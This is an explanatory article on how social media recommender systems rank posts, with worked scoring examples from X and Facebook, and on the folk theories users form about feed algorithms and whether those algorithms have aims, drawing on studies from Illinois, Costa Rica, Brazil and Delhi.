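# How people picture recommender algorithms, and whether engagement optimizers pursue goals

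## What does a feed recommender compute?

A recommender system, or recommender, selects and orders items such as posts or videos for a particular user. Amazon made the technique widely known in the late 1990s with its product suggestions, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media platforms mostly adopted it later, in the 2010s. Before 2016, Twitter showed people posts and reposts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Today recommenders order the main feeds, the lists of posts that users see, on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter).

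Many users have a view of what "the algorithm" is trying to do, and some researchers argue that a system built to raise engagement (recorded actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time) can do so by changing what its users want. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of what the software calculates. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan argues that the main ideas behind these algorithms are simple and similar across platforms, even where companies keep the details private.

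A platform company wants advertising revenue and users who come back, but it can't measure either goal post by post to decide what to show a person at a given moment. It can measure engagement, because nearly every post on the screen produces a record of what the user did with it. Engagement therefore stands in for those goals as the objective, the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to increase. The ranking function is the rule that gives each candidate post a score and sorts the posts by it.

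### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X provides the most detailed current example because it publishes code for its main feed, "For You". X (2026) describes the sequence in the notes to its May release.

The first step, candidate generation, is a fast and rough search that collects a pool of posts, because scoring every post on the platform for every user would take far too long. On X, the pool comes mainly from recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts from elsewhere on the platform that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A single request gathers a few thousand candidates, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

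A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to take each of several actions. These include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering on the post and following its author. They also include tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, which signal displeasure. The network scores each post without reference to the other candidates.

The third step turns many predictions into one number:

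score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions the company wants users to take have positive weights, and unwanted actions have negative weights. The network learns the probability of each action from data, while people at the company choose the weights.

The system then adjusts the scores, which accounts for much of what a feed feels like. In JOPR's reading of the August code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, and the third 43.75 percent, down to a floor of 25 percent, which stops one prolific account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. The system may move one post from a little-known author up to around fifteenth place to test whether anyone likes it. A last pass penalises posts that are too similar to each other. The system then checks the top 50 posts for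 spam, violence and similar problems, and 35 reach the user.

The weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. In August, X gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, and people mistakenly concluded from the ratio that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model gives a viewer a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 1-in-10,000 chance of reporting it, the like contributes +0.05 and the report −0.0234, so their net effect on the post's score is positive. Reports are so rare that they would barely affect the score without a very large weight.

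### Similar users, similar posts

In Narayanan's summary, the recommender estimates these probabilities from how similar users engaged with similar posts.

Two users can be similar in whom they follow, in their age, language and location, or in their past behaviour. Behaviour matters most because there is so much of it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. Demographic details help mainly when a user is new. Posts can be similar in content or in who engaged with them, and the second measure matters more as a post accumulates engagement.

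In a toy example adapted from Narayanan, every video has two numbers, one for whether it is funny and one for whether it is informative. Each user has two matching numbers for how much they care about each quality. The model multiplies each pair of numbers and adds the results to get a score. For a user who cares only about jokes, (1, 0), and a video that is both funny and informative, (1, 1), the score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. For a user who likes both qualities, the same video scores 2, so the model predicts a more favorable response. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody decides what they stand for. An algorithm finds the values that best reproduce past engagement, and these may not correspond to anything a person would name. X uses this method to find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, with one neural network turning the user into a list of numbers and another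 doing the same for posts.

The predictions are weak for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok. He says this is because people are hard to predict, and thinks the systems do much better in aggregate, at finding posts that many people will respond to or matching an obscure post to its small audience.

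### One ranking by hand

In this example, any of three posts could appear at the top of one user's feed: a friend's wedding photo, a shocking news clip, or a question about whether people should tip in cafés. The probabilities below are invented, and larger than real ones to make the sums easy to follow. Both sets of weights give 1 point for a like and 15 for a comment, but Set A gives 30 for a reshare and Set B gives 1.5.

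| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score, Set A | Score, Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| News clip | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Tipping question | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For the news clip under Set A, the sum is 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 + 0.03 × 30 = 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.90 = 1.09. The clip ranks first, the tipping question second and the photo last. Under Set B, the clip's reshare term falls from 0.90 to 0.045, and the clip moves to last place and the tipping question to first.

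Both columns have the same user, posts and predictions. They differ only because of one number that someone set in a configuration file. The photo is by far the most likeable of the three posts, but it never ranks first. A weight of 15 on comments is enough to keep it behind a post that starts arguments.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The two reshare weights in the example are real. Facebook used both.

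In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which used no machine learning. Engineers decided by hand how much a photo should count compared with a text post and how to measure a user's closeness to the poster, and the formula favored newer posts. Machine learning replaced EdgeRank, and in 2018 the company added a score called "meaningful social interactions". Facebook said the purpose was to show people more from friends and family and less from media outlets and brands. Narayanan reconstructed the score's formula from Facebook's public statements and from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked. The formula multiplied the predicted probability of each kind of interaction by a hand-set weight, added up the results, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster.

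Facebook counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. Narayanan suggests this was presumably meant to identify posts that might go viral and promote them further. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach, which was roughly the opposite of what the company had intended. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

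Comments kept their high weight, however, and now outweighed everything else. Since divisive posts reliably attract comments, Narayanan infers that the repair may have backfired too. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the leaked record is sparse after the first half of 2020. The episode does show that the engineers had little control, since they could adjust only a few settings and the results also depended on how millions of users and publishers reacted.

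### Three ways to learn from users

Engineers can train a recommender in several ways, and the differences matter for any claim that a recommender plans ahead.

In supervised prediction, engineers give a model past cases with known outcomes and adjust it until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a feed, a case is a user paired with a post, and the outcome is, for example, whether the user commented. The model learns only to predict outcomes, and the ranking function chooses what to show in a separate step.

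A contextual bandit (named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine) learns to make the choice itself. It takes in the situation, picks an option, and receives the reward for that option only. Because it gets no information about the options it passed over, it sometimes has to try uncertain ones, which is called exploration. It treats each choice separately, without accounting for how showing a post today might change the user by tomorrow. Narayanan describes platforms using bandits to automate part of their A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users.

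Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward to choose actions in sequence, where one action can alter the situation in which the next takes place. The usual quantity to maximise is a sum of rewards over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ (gamma) is a number from 0 up to 1 that sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0 only the immediate payoff matters, and the result is a myopic system. With γ close to 1 it is a long-horizon system, which could score better by showing a duller video now if that led to more viewing next month. How far platforms run long-horizon systems in production is a question for separate evidence.

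People at a platform can also account for long-term effects without relying on the model. In a year-long A/B test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it. A team with that result can change the product even if every model in it is myopic. But such tests are slow, and platforms reserve them for a few important decisions.

### What people do and what they say they want

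All of this machinery learns mainly from behaviour. Economists use the term revealed preferences for what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preferences are what the person says they want on reflection, for example in a survey.

Netflix began with stated preferences. Its million-dollar contest in 2006 asked researchers to predict the star ratings that customers gave to films. Social platforms relied on behavior instead because it provided more data. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches, even though the site also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, because watches were orders of magnitude more plentiful. TikTok users provide a signal with even less effort, by swiping.

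People's behaviour is an uncertain guide to what they want. They pay more attention to whatever is at the top of a list, so a click partly reflects the post's position, and engineers have to correct for that. A deeper problem is that quick reactions can differ from considered judgements. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that she later regrets watching. The system records the angry video as a success and the reminder as a failure, but she might well label them the other way round.

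In early 2021, Facebook surveyed users on which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to tell them apart. The first successful model reduced objectionable posts, but people also opened the app less often. Facebook deployed a weaker version.

### X and LinkedIn in 2026

Twitter's first code release, in March 2023, is now out of date, though its outline looks familiar. It gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, which Narayanan also wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He welcomed the high weight on negative feedback as a way for users to improve their own feeds.

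The present system dates from a release on 20 January 2026, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, covered at the time. Its predictions come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, whose design X adapted from the Grok-1 language model of its sister company xAI. The network takes in a user's engagement history and a set of candidate posts, and outputs probabilities. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", which refers to the inputs to the predictions. The weights on actions remained, and Machine Learning At Scale, a practitioner's newsletter, counted 22 weighted actions in the May code.

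Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers found the January release of limited use. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, objected in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the data behind the model remained unclear. X partly addressed the criticism by publishing the working weights, which Antipov (2026) dates to 13 August in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying a post's link 20. Each second of predicted viewing added 0.004.

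The same code includes a fix similar to Facebook's. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, because angry replies count as replies. 404 Media quotes him as saying that X therefore gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. In JOPR's reading, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large rather than 15 times.

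X has kept changing the numbers, so an account of "what the algorithm rewards" can go out of date within weeks. The latest figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted account by one user, Mick, of a release that followed 24 November 2026. Mick puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August, with three intermediate values in the months between. The release also extends the use of labels for posts that fish for replies. X says such posts earn no points for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch is on. In October, Elon Musk, who owns X, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

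LinkedIn has explored a more radical design, in which a language model does the ranking. *360Brew* (Hamed Firooz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 150 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The model reads a description of a member and the member's history as text, then predicts how that member will respond to an item. This single model matched or outperformed the specialised systems then in use on more than 30 prediction tasks from across the site. Those comparisons used recorded data, so they don't show how much of the live feed such a model ranks.

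## What do users believe about how the algorithm works?

Hardly any users have seen the code behind their feeds, and most platforms publish none of it. People still form ideas about why one post appears and another doesn't, based on patterns they notice and things they hear from friends, and they act on those ideas. Researchers call these ideas folk theories, which are informal beliefs that users form to explain or predict what a technical system does.

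### Two ideas about a thermostat

An early and influential case concerns home thermostats. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) described two beliefs about how they work, inferred from interviews in Michigan. Under the feedback theory, a thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. Under the valve theory, it works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right and the valve theory as wrong.

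Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the thermostat dial to a gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly and then turn it down, although he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful. He called himself ignorant about thermostats, but he gave a complete account of how they work, with rules for using them.

The valve theory worked fairly well for people who held it. Someone who thinks of the dial as a valve expects a higher setting to burn more fuel, and it does, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly insisted that turning the heat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to warm the furniture again in the morning. Kempton concluded that the best theory for designing a thermostat may not be the best one for using it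 at home.

Kempton used "folk" to mean that a social group shares the belief and picks it up from everyday experience or from other people. He used "theory" to mean that the belief applies to many similar situations, allows predictions and guides behaviour. The psychologists Gelman and Legare later defined folk theories as intuitive causal theories that people construct to explain, interpret and intervene in the world. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) applied that definition to social media in *Algorithms ruin everything* and found it too strict, because it requires a claim about causes. They also count assumptions and attitudes about a system's consequences, such as the complaint that algorithms ruin everything.

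A folk theory is also looser than a mental model. A person with a mental model can run it in their head to predict what the system will do next, and the model is good if those predictions come true. People judge a folk theory more by whether it helps them get what they want. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a student from India who believed that hashtags were the main thing deciding who saw an Instagram post. After the student began using them, the posts got more attention from the intended audience, so the theory was useful even though it may have been wrong about Instagram.

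### Forty Facebook users in Illinois

Researchers had to find out whether people knew a ranking function existed before asking how they explained it. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, with quotas for gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. According to Social Science Space, the study ran from April to November 2013, about seven years after Facebook launched its News Feed.

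The researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend, Sarah, had shared a public post, and whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 percent) said it would. They believed that Facebook showed them everything their friends and followed pages posted. If they missed something, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or hadn't visited often enough.

The team then opened FeedVis, a program they had written for the study. One column showed everything the person's friends had posted over a week or less, and the column beside it showed the posts Facebook had included in the feed. Many of the 25 participants were startled by how much longer the first column was, and one compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix".

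Several also discovered that they had misjudged their friends. Seven had assumed that certain people didn't post on Facebook. A few thought a friend had left the site. Others thought a friend was choosing not to share things with them. One said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person." These people had no theory of the algorithm and attributed what they saw to their friends instead.

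Of the 15 people who already knew about the filtering, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more than others. Seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything several hundred friends posted, so Facebook must be leaving some of it out. Only three had learned of it from the news or other people. (Some gave more than one answer.) The aware group opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the others, though a few very heavy users probably raise the first average. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, since Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. Number of friends and years on the site made no noticeable difference, so people don't seem to discover the filter just by looking at a filtered feed for a long time.

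Much of the anger faded during the session. When participants could rearrange the results, they moved 43 percent of their friends between "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, but only 17 percent of the individual posts. More than half came to appreciate the filtering, often after seeing how many of the hidden posts were birthday messages between other people. Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later, and 21 of them said they had begun to manipulate their feeds by changing settings or being more deliberate about what they liked. Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

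The 62.5 percent figure comes from a sample of 40 people around one university town more than a decade ago, and 21 of them were students or employees of the university. It isn't an estimate for Facebook users in general, especially not for users today.

### Ten theories, two of them usable

While exploring FeedVis, participants talked about how the filtering might work, and the team kept that material for later. Eslami and colleagues published ten theories in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). That paper also describes interviews with 40 Facebook users, very probably the same people, so the two papers are best read as one study. The theories below follow Quartz's article *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

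| Theory | What people believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo or video |
| Original content | Your own photo travels further than one you share from another page |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you, such as fellow rugby players |
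| Control panel | Hiding posts and changing settings affects what you see later |
| Loud and quiet friends | How much a friend posts must matter, or one person could bury everyone else |
| Fresh blood | A friend you have just added gets extra exposure |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is powerful and perceptive, and nobody can know how it works |
| Randomness | Facebook shows some share of a friend's posts, picked by chance |

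Most of these theories pick out one input and guess whether it makes a post more or less likely to appear. The Eye of Providence theory instead credits Facebook with something like perception. One man who kept seeing very liberal posts took them as a sign that Facebook had worked out his politics.

People could also combine theories. The user quoted in the paper's title liked a subject but didn't want to hear about it all the time, so they "liked" posts about it and then hid them.

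The researchers also tried an interface with "seams", visible hints about what the automated system was doing. People who used it quickly developed theories and made plans based on them. In a later talk, paraphrased in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios*, Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, said that people came up with new theories after seeing what the feed left out, for example that Facebook was wisely removing material that would have bored them. Some of the beliefs in this literature may therefore have formed only minutes before a researcher recorded them.

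At the end, the team set practical tasks, such as getting a cousin's post to appear in the feed. Participants drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel. That makes sense, because those two suggest actions to take. Believing in fresh blood, the theory that the feed favors new friends, doesn't help with a cousin who is already a friend, and people who think the feed is random have no way to influence it. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change their feeds, and one of them said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

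### Theories about a system nobody had seen

In February 2016, tens of thousands of Twitter users began explaining a feed they had never seen, whereas the Illinois participants had explained one they used every day. BuzzFeed News had reported that Twitter would stop showing posts in chronological order and let an algorithm rank them by relevance. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz call the report false, because Twitter did not make the change it described. The hashtag #RIPTwitter spread anyway, and the researchers collected 102,827 English-language tweets with it over five days.

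The researchers classified 10,050 tweets by hand and used them to train software to sort the rest. Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68 percent were negative and only 77 were positive. Just under a quarter (2,321) expressed some theory of what the algorithm would do.

Most of these theories were vague. A third said only that the algorithm would affect the timeline somehow, usually for the worse. Another 713 tweets, or 30.7 percent of those with a theory (the paper prints 20.7), described the algorithm only as not chronological. About 5 percent expected a copy of another platform, typically Facebook. The remaining 31 percent said how the algorithm would choose tweets. Some people expected Twitter to favour popular posts and accounts, others expected it to show whatever Twitter wanted them to see, and the smallest group thought Twitter would try to predict what each user would find relevant.

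People with a more specific theory tended to make a more specific complaint, and general anger usually went with the vaguest theory. Of the tweets that described the change as a grab for money and expressed a theory, about two-thirds predicted that Twitter would push its own choices. The researchers suggest that knowing more may help people object in ways a designer could act on. It is equally possible that some people write fuller tweets, with more of both theory and complaint.

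These numbers count tweets of at most 140 characters, written by people who had joined a protest. Someone who tweeted only an insult may well have had a theory of how the algorithm worked. The tweets do show that people can have firm expectations of a ranking system they have never used, and that in 2016 they borrowed many of those expectations from Facebook.

### Where the theories come from

In their 2018 study of how people form folk theories, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at and around a large Midwestern university about whichever of Facebook, Instagram or Twitter they posted to most. The study focused on who participants thought would see their posts, and why. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, then asked them to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. The participant then received extra cards with factors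 from earlier research, which they could use or ignore.

Almost everyone (89 percent) drew on what they had seen on the platform. One person's Instagram suggestions had filled up with weightlifting videos, while their brother's showed cats and some professional wrestling. The family thought the wrestling appeared because he had once liked a post with the wrestler John Cena in it. An exchange student from Singapore ruled out location as a factor because posts from new friends in America didn't rank above posts from home. Another participant had seen a button for hiding similar content and concluded that content must matter, since otherwise there would be no reason for the button.

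Half the participants combined such observations with information from outside. One of them had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed. A boyfriend who had read this in a Reddit post confirmed it, and each source made the belief feel more certain.

People also filled gaps in their knowledge by reasoning about the company. One participant thought Instagram would put celebrities first because they bring in money, then added several rules from personal experience, such as a boost for people who haven't posted in a while. The finished theories usually combined several factors like this, unlike the single-factor theories in the Facebook study. The method partly explains the difference, because working with a stack of cards encourages people to form theories with several parts.

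Participants who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, while those who relied only on outside sources all had below-average skills. The second group can't have contained more than three people, so its result is weak evidence.

They also judged how firmly people held their theories. They classified about 61 percent of people as having malleable theories and 29 percent as having rigid ones, and couldn't classify the rest. One person, who guessed that they understood 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in their theory after receiving the new cards. Another rejected every new card and trusted personal observation. Some of the flexibility might be politeness, because people may feel that a card a researcher hands them belongs somewhere. Bill, by contrast, worked out a partial feedback theory under questioning to explain his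 parents' furnace, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

A wrong theory can harm some users. DeVito (2021) describes people who rely on folk theories to decide what is safe to post when reaching the wrong audience could bring stigma, harassment or physical threats.

### From mechanisms to attitudes

Another line of research asks what people think algorithms are like, more than how they sort posts. The media researchers Ytre-Arne and Moe distinguished five theories of this kind in 2020:

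- **Confining:** algorithms narrow what a person gets to see.
- **Practical:** they save effort by finding useful things.
- **Reductive:** they work from a crude picture of who someone is.
- **Intangible:** they operate out of sight and are hard to grasp.
- **Exploitative:** they turn people's data and attention into profit.

These are folk theories only in the wider sense that DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz adopted. A person can hold them alongside the ten Facebook theories. For example, someone might believe that the feed follows their likes (personal engagement) and also that those likes describe them poorly (reductive).

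Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 active Instagram users of varied backgrounds and nationalities. They found versions of all five theories and added three. Some users saw the algorithm as controllable, meaning they could influence or manage it. Some saw it as representative, meaning a feed reflects its owner's interests and identity, so other people's feeds offer clues about what those people are like. Some saw it as influential, shaping what people perceive, think and do.

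Prenga and Horneber argue that highly personalised platforms differ enough from other media to need new theories. Their case is stronger for some of the three theories than for others. "Controllable" looks much like the two theories that Facebook users in Illinois had used more than a decade earlier. "Representative" seems newer, though there is already a hint of it in the cats and wrestling in the brother's feed. "Influential" is a lay version of a claim that researchers dispute, that recommenders change their users.

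### Delhi, WhatsApp and karma

Nearly all the interviews so far took place in the United States, but between May and August 2024, a researcher interviewed 30 urban Indians. Most were upper-middle-class, and 24 lived in Delhi. They talked mainly about Instagram. The researcher avoided the word "algorithm" until the last set of questions, but most participants had already used it.

The Indian participants' most common theory was personal engagement, which Americans might also have suggested. Other beliefs reflected local habits. Many Indians use WhatsApp for almost everything, and some participants suspected that their private WhatsApp messages affected what Instagram showed them, since Meta owns both. Several thought their phones listened to conversations, which researchers have also found elsewhere as a belief.

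Some believed that their friends' activity shaped their own feeds. One woman worried that if other people's searches were showing up in her feed, hers must be showing up in theirs. Another complained that a single funny video from a friend could disrupt her whole feed. The researcher connects this belief to the importance of interdependence in Indian culture. That may be right, but the study had no comparison group, and one of the young Americans in the 2018 interviews had a similar theory that posts from strangers appear because a friend has commented on them.

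Culture shows more clearly in how people justified their beliefs. One man invoked karma, the idea that what happens to you follows from what you do, to explain why users should take responsibility for their feeds. A woman said that Instagram had her *kundli*, the birth chart used in Vedic astrology to make predictions. Knowledge of algorithms also carried status. Several participants contrasted themselves with "the masses", who they thought had no idea that algorithms existed. The interviewer came from the same social class as the participants and may have unintentionally encouraged this contrast.

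### How common is each belief?

Interviews are good for discovering that a belief exists, how its parts fit together and what someone does because of it. Nobody writing a questionnaire in 2013 would have included the fresh blood theory. But interviews with 20 or 40 volunteers can't show what percentage of all users hold a belief, and an interview can create the belief that it records. "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me," Bill told Kempton. What people describe may also differ from what they do. Kempton had two years of thermostat records from 26 houses in New Jersey, and in one house someone adjusted the dial almost every waking hour, as a person who held the valve theory might. He hadn't interviewed those families, so he couldn't check whether they held the theory or just disagreed with each other about the temperature.

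Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024), in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy*, reviewed 169 publications on what people understand about algorithms. Interviews were the most common method, used in 42 publications, while 25 relied on ordinary surveys. Researchers studied users' own views of algorithms in 102 publications and compared users' knowledge with established facts in only 15. Platforms keep the details of their algorithms secret and change them often, so researchers frequently have no correct answer to compare with. A few have tested folk theories against real feeds, with mixed results. The review also found no studies that followed the same people over time. Awareness has probably grown since 2013, and the contrast between Champaign and Delhi fits that, but the people, platforms and countries were all different.

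French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people. They then surveyed a second sample of 1,547 and used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, and repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people. They found four theories for both platforms: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. This is better evidence that these beliefs are widespread than any interview study could offer. The same person can lean towards both the assistant and the observer, because factor analysis groups answers rather than people.

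It is hard to measure how common a single theory is. Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. Of the 12 people he interviewed in depth, two held all of it and at least three held part of it. In Wales, researchers asked residents of 38 new houses whether a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full, and 62 percent said yes. When a third team asked 43 college students in Massachusetts a similar question, between 24 and 46 percent would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on which comparable situations the team had asked about first.

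A survey about feeds would presumably face the same problem, with less agreement on the right answer. Researchers have since developed standard questionnaires on algorithms, and Gagrčin and colleagues describe two. One measures awareness of things like content filtering and automated decisions, and the other tests knowledge of where algorithms operate, what data they use and what they are for. Both measure how much a person knows, not which folk theory that person would use to explain a missing post.

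## Do users think the algorithm has aims, and whose?

In one TikTok video, the actress and director Natalie Morales describes how she came to direct a Hollywood film after years of rejection. Her caption reads, "If you're seeing this the algorithm wants you to follow your dream." *In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a type of video whose creators present its appearance in someone's feed as a sign. Other users say the algorithm wants to please them, or wants to keep them scrolling. "Wants" can express at least four different beliefs in such statements.

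| Belief | What "the algorithm wants me to watch this" would mean |
|---|---|
| The software has aims | The program itself is trying to get me to watch |
| The company has aims | The company earns money if I watch, and its software serves that purpose |
| The feed mirrors the user | I'm the kind of person who likes this |
| The feed carries a message | Fate, God or some other power meant me to see this |

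A person can hold several of these beliefs at once and express more than one in a single remark. The differences matter because they lead people to react differently to a feed they dislike. Someone who blames the company may leave the platform, while someone who thinks the feed reflects who they are may start to worry about themselves. Whether the software has aims is a separate question, which depends on what counts as an agent.

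### A buddy or a machine

The clearest evidence that some users think of the software as a kind of person comes from a study of people who use the music service Spotify. Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, interviewed 30 people in Costa Rica in 2018 and held focus groups with another 22 in 2019. They asked the focus groups to draw how Spotify worked and how it came to recommend particular songs.

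Some participants described Spotify as a social being that watched them and gave them music in return. They called it "my little buddy" and drew it with eyes, hands, legs, hair or a smile. Pablo, a 23-year-old electrical engineer, said that "the little dummy" always knew what he wanted to hear, whether he was sad, upset or happy. When others in her group called Spotify "very intense" and "a stalker", a student named Gloriana said she wouldn't want to humanize it, but the alternative she suggested, "online hacker", also describes a person.

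Other participants described a machine that gives good results if you put the right things in. They called it "a very long code" or "a feedback control system", and drew squares and circles. Juliana, a PhD student, deleted songs she disliked and told her streaming services "Not this", which she called training them. The researchers remark that she could have been talking about a pet. "Training" is ambiguous here, since people train dogs, which have aims of their own, but also climbing roses.

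Both groups thought that Spotify used listening habits, moods and the properties of the music. People who pictured Spotify as a buddy tended to think it worked out what was typical of listeners like them, while people who pictured it as a machine thought it focused on each individual. Technical training didn't determine which view people held, since some engineers personified Spotify and some artists thought of it as a system. Some people held both theories. The participants were heavy users, mostly with a university education, and the researchers don't report how many held each view.

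TikTok users can feel close to the algorithm they train. For *Becoming intimate with algorithms*, Strecker (2025) interviewed 20 Brazilians who had used the app for at least a year, most of them highly educated and in their twenties. Fifteen described ways to "train", "tame" or "educate" the algorithm, such as liking videos, searching for topics or pressing "not interested". One said Instagram was for connecting with people, but on TikTok "the relationship is between me and the algorithm", and each video was like a new conversation. Another compared using the app to sharing a secret. Some felt TikTok had known about their breakups or eating disorders.

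Strecker calls this a form of intimacy. It is good evidence that people can feel known by a feed, but they could feel that way without believing the feed wants anything.

Translation makes some of these remarks harder to interpret. The Portuguese pronoun *ele* means "he", but it also means "it" when the noun is masculine, as *algoritmo* is. Strecker's master's thesis is titled "Eu quero que ele me conheça", and the same thought appears in the English paper as "I want it to know me". "I want him to know me" would be equally correct and would sound much more like a belief in a person. The Costa Rican drawings avoid this problem because grammar doesn't require anyone to draw a face.

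The phrase "the algorithm" may encourage people to imagine a single character. *Putting trust to the test* (Schellewald, 2025), a study with 30 young adults in Britain, describes "the TikTok algorithm" that people engage with as "an imagined singular machine entity". A real feed comes from a series of programs, filters and adjustments, with weights that employees choose. Users see only the finished list, so it is natural for them to credit one author.

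### The company behind the feed

Maria, in one of the Costa Rican focus groups, treated Spotify's software and the company as one insincere acquaintance. She thought he wanted her friendship only "because he is making money" and felt nothing behind his smile. Some of the people who protested against Twitter's ranked timeline in 2016 said more directly that they expected to see whatever Twitter wanted them to see.

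Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, found similar suspicions among 21 people with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. In seven workshops in 2024, participants discussed how feeds affected them and designed better ones. Many thought companies deliberately used their interactions against them. The researchers divide this into a belief about motive (companies keep people on the platform to make money) and a belief about method (the feed turns every interaction into more engagement, at the expense of well-being). One participant complained that companies fill feeds with "stuff they want you to see, not stuff you want to see".

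These beliefs affected how people responded to advice. Some platforms show messages telling users to stop scrolling or take a break. One participant found them "very patronizing because it was from the platform", while another found similar messages helpful when they came from creators. The first participant therefore seems to have objected to the platform's motives rather than to the advice.

Milton and colleagues write that participants believed companies had malicious intentions and deliberately affected their well-being. Most of the quotations support a weaker claim. One person said feeds "prioritize attention and engagement over users' well-being", and another said platforms don't care whether someone clicks out of love or hatred. A company that sets out to make people miserable has a different aim from one that accepts misery as a side effect of pursuing engagement, even if users feel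 equally bad. The team took notes instead of recording the workshops, so it may have lost some of these distinctions.

People can also hold a company to a purpose they approve of. For *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users in the United States for seven weeks in 2019. They completed a different task each week, including writing a letter to the head of a social media company, and then gave an interview. DeVito uses the term "platform spirit" for "the user's perception of what a platform is and what it is for". People form this perception from the company's stated mission, how it has behaved over time and what the platform lets them do.

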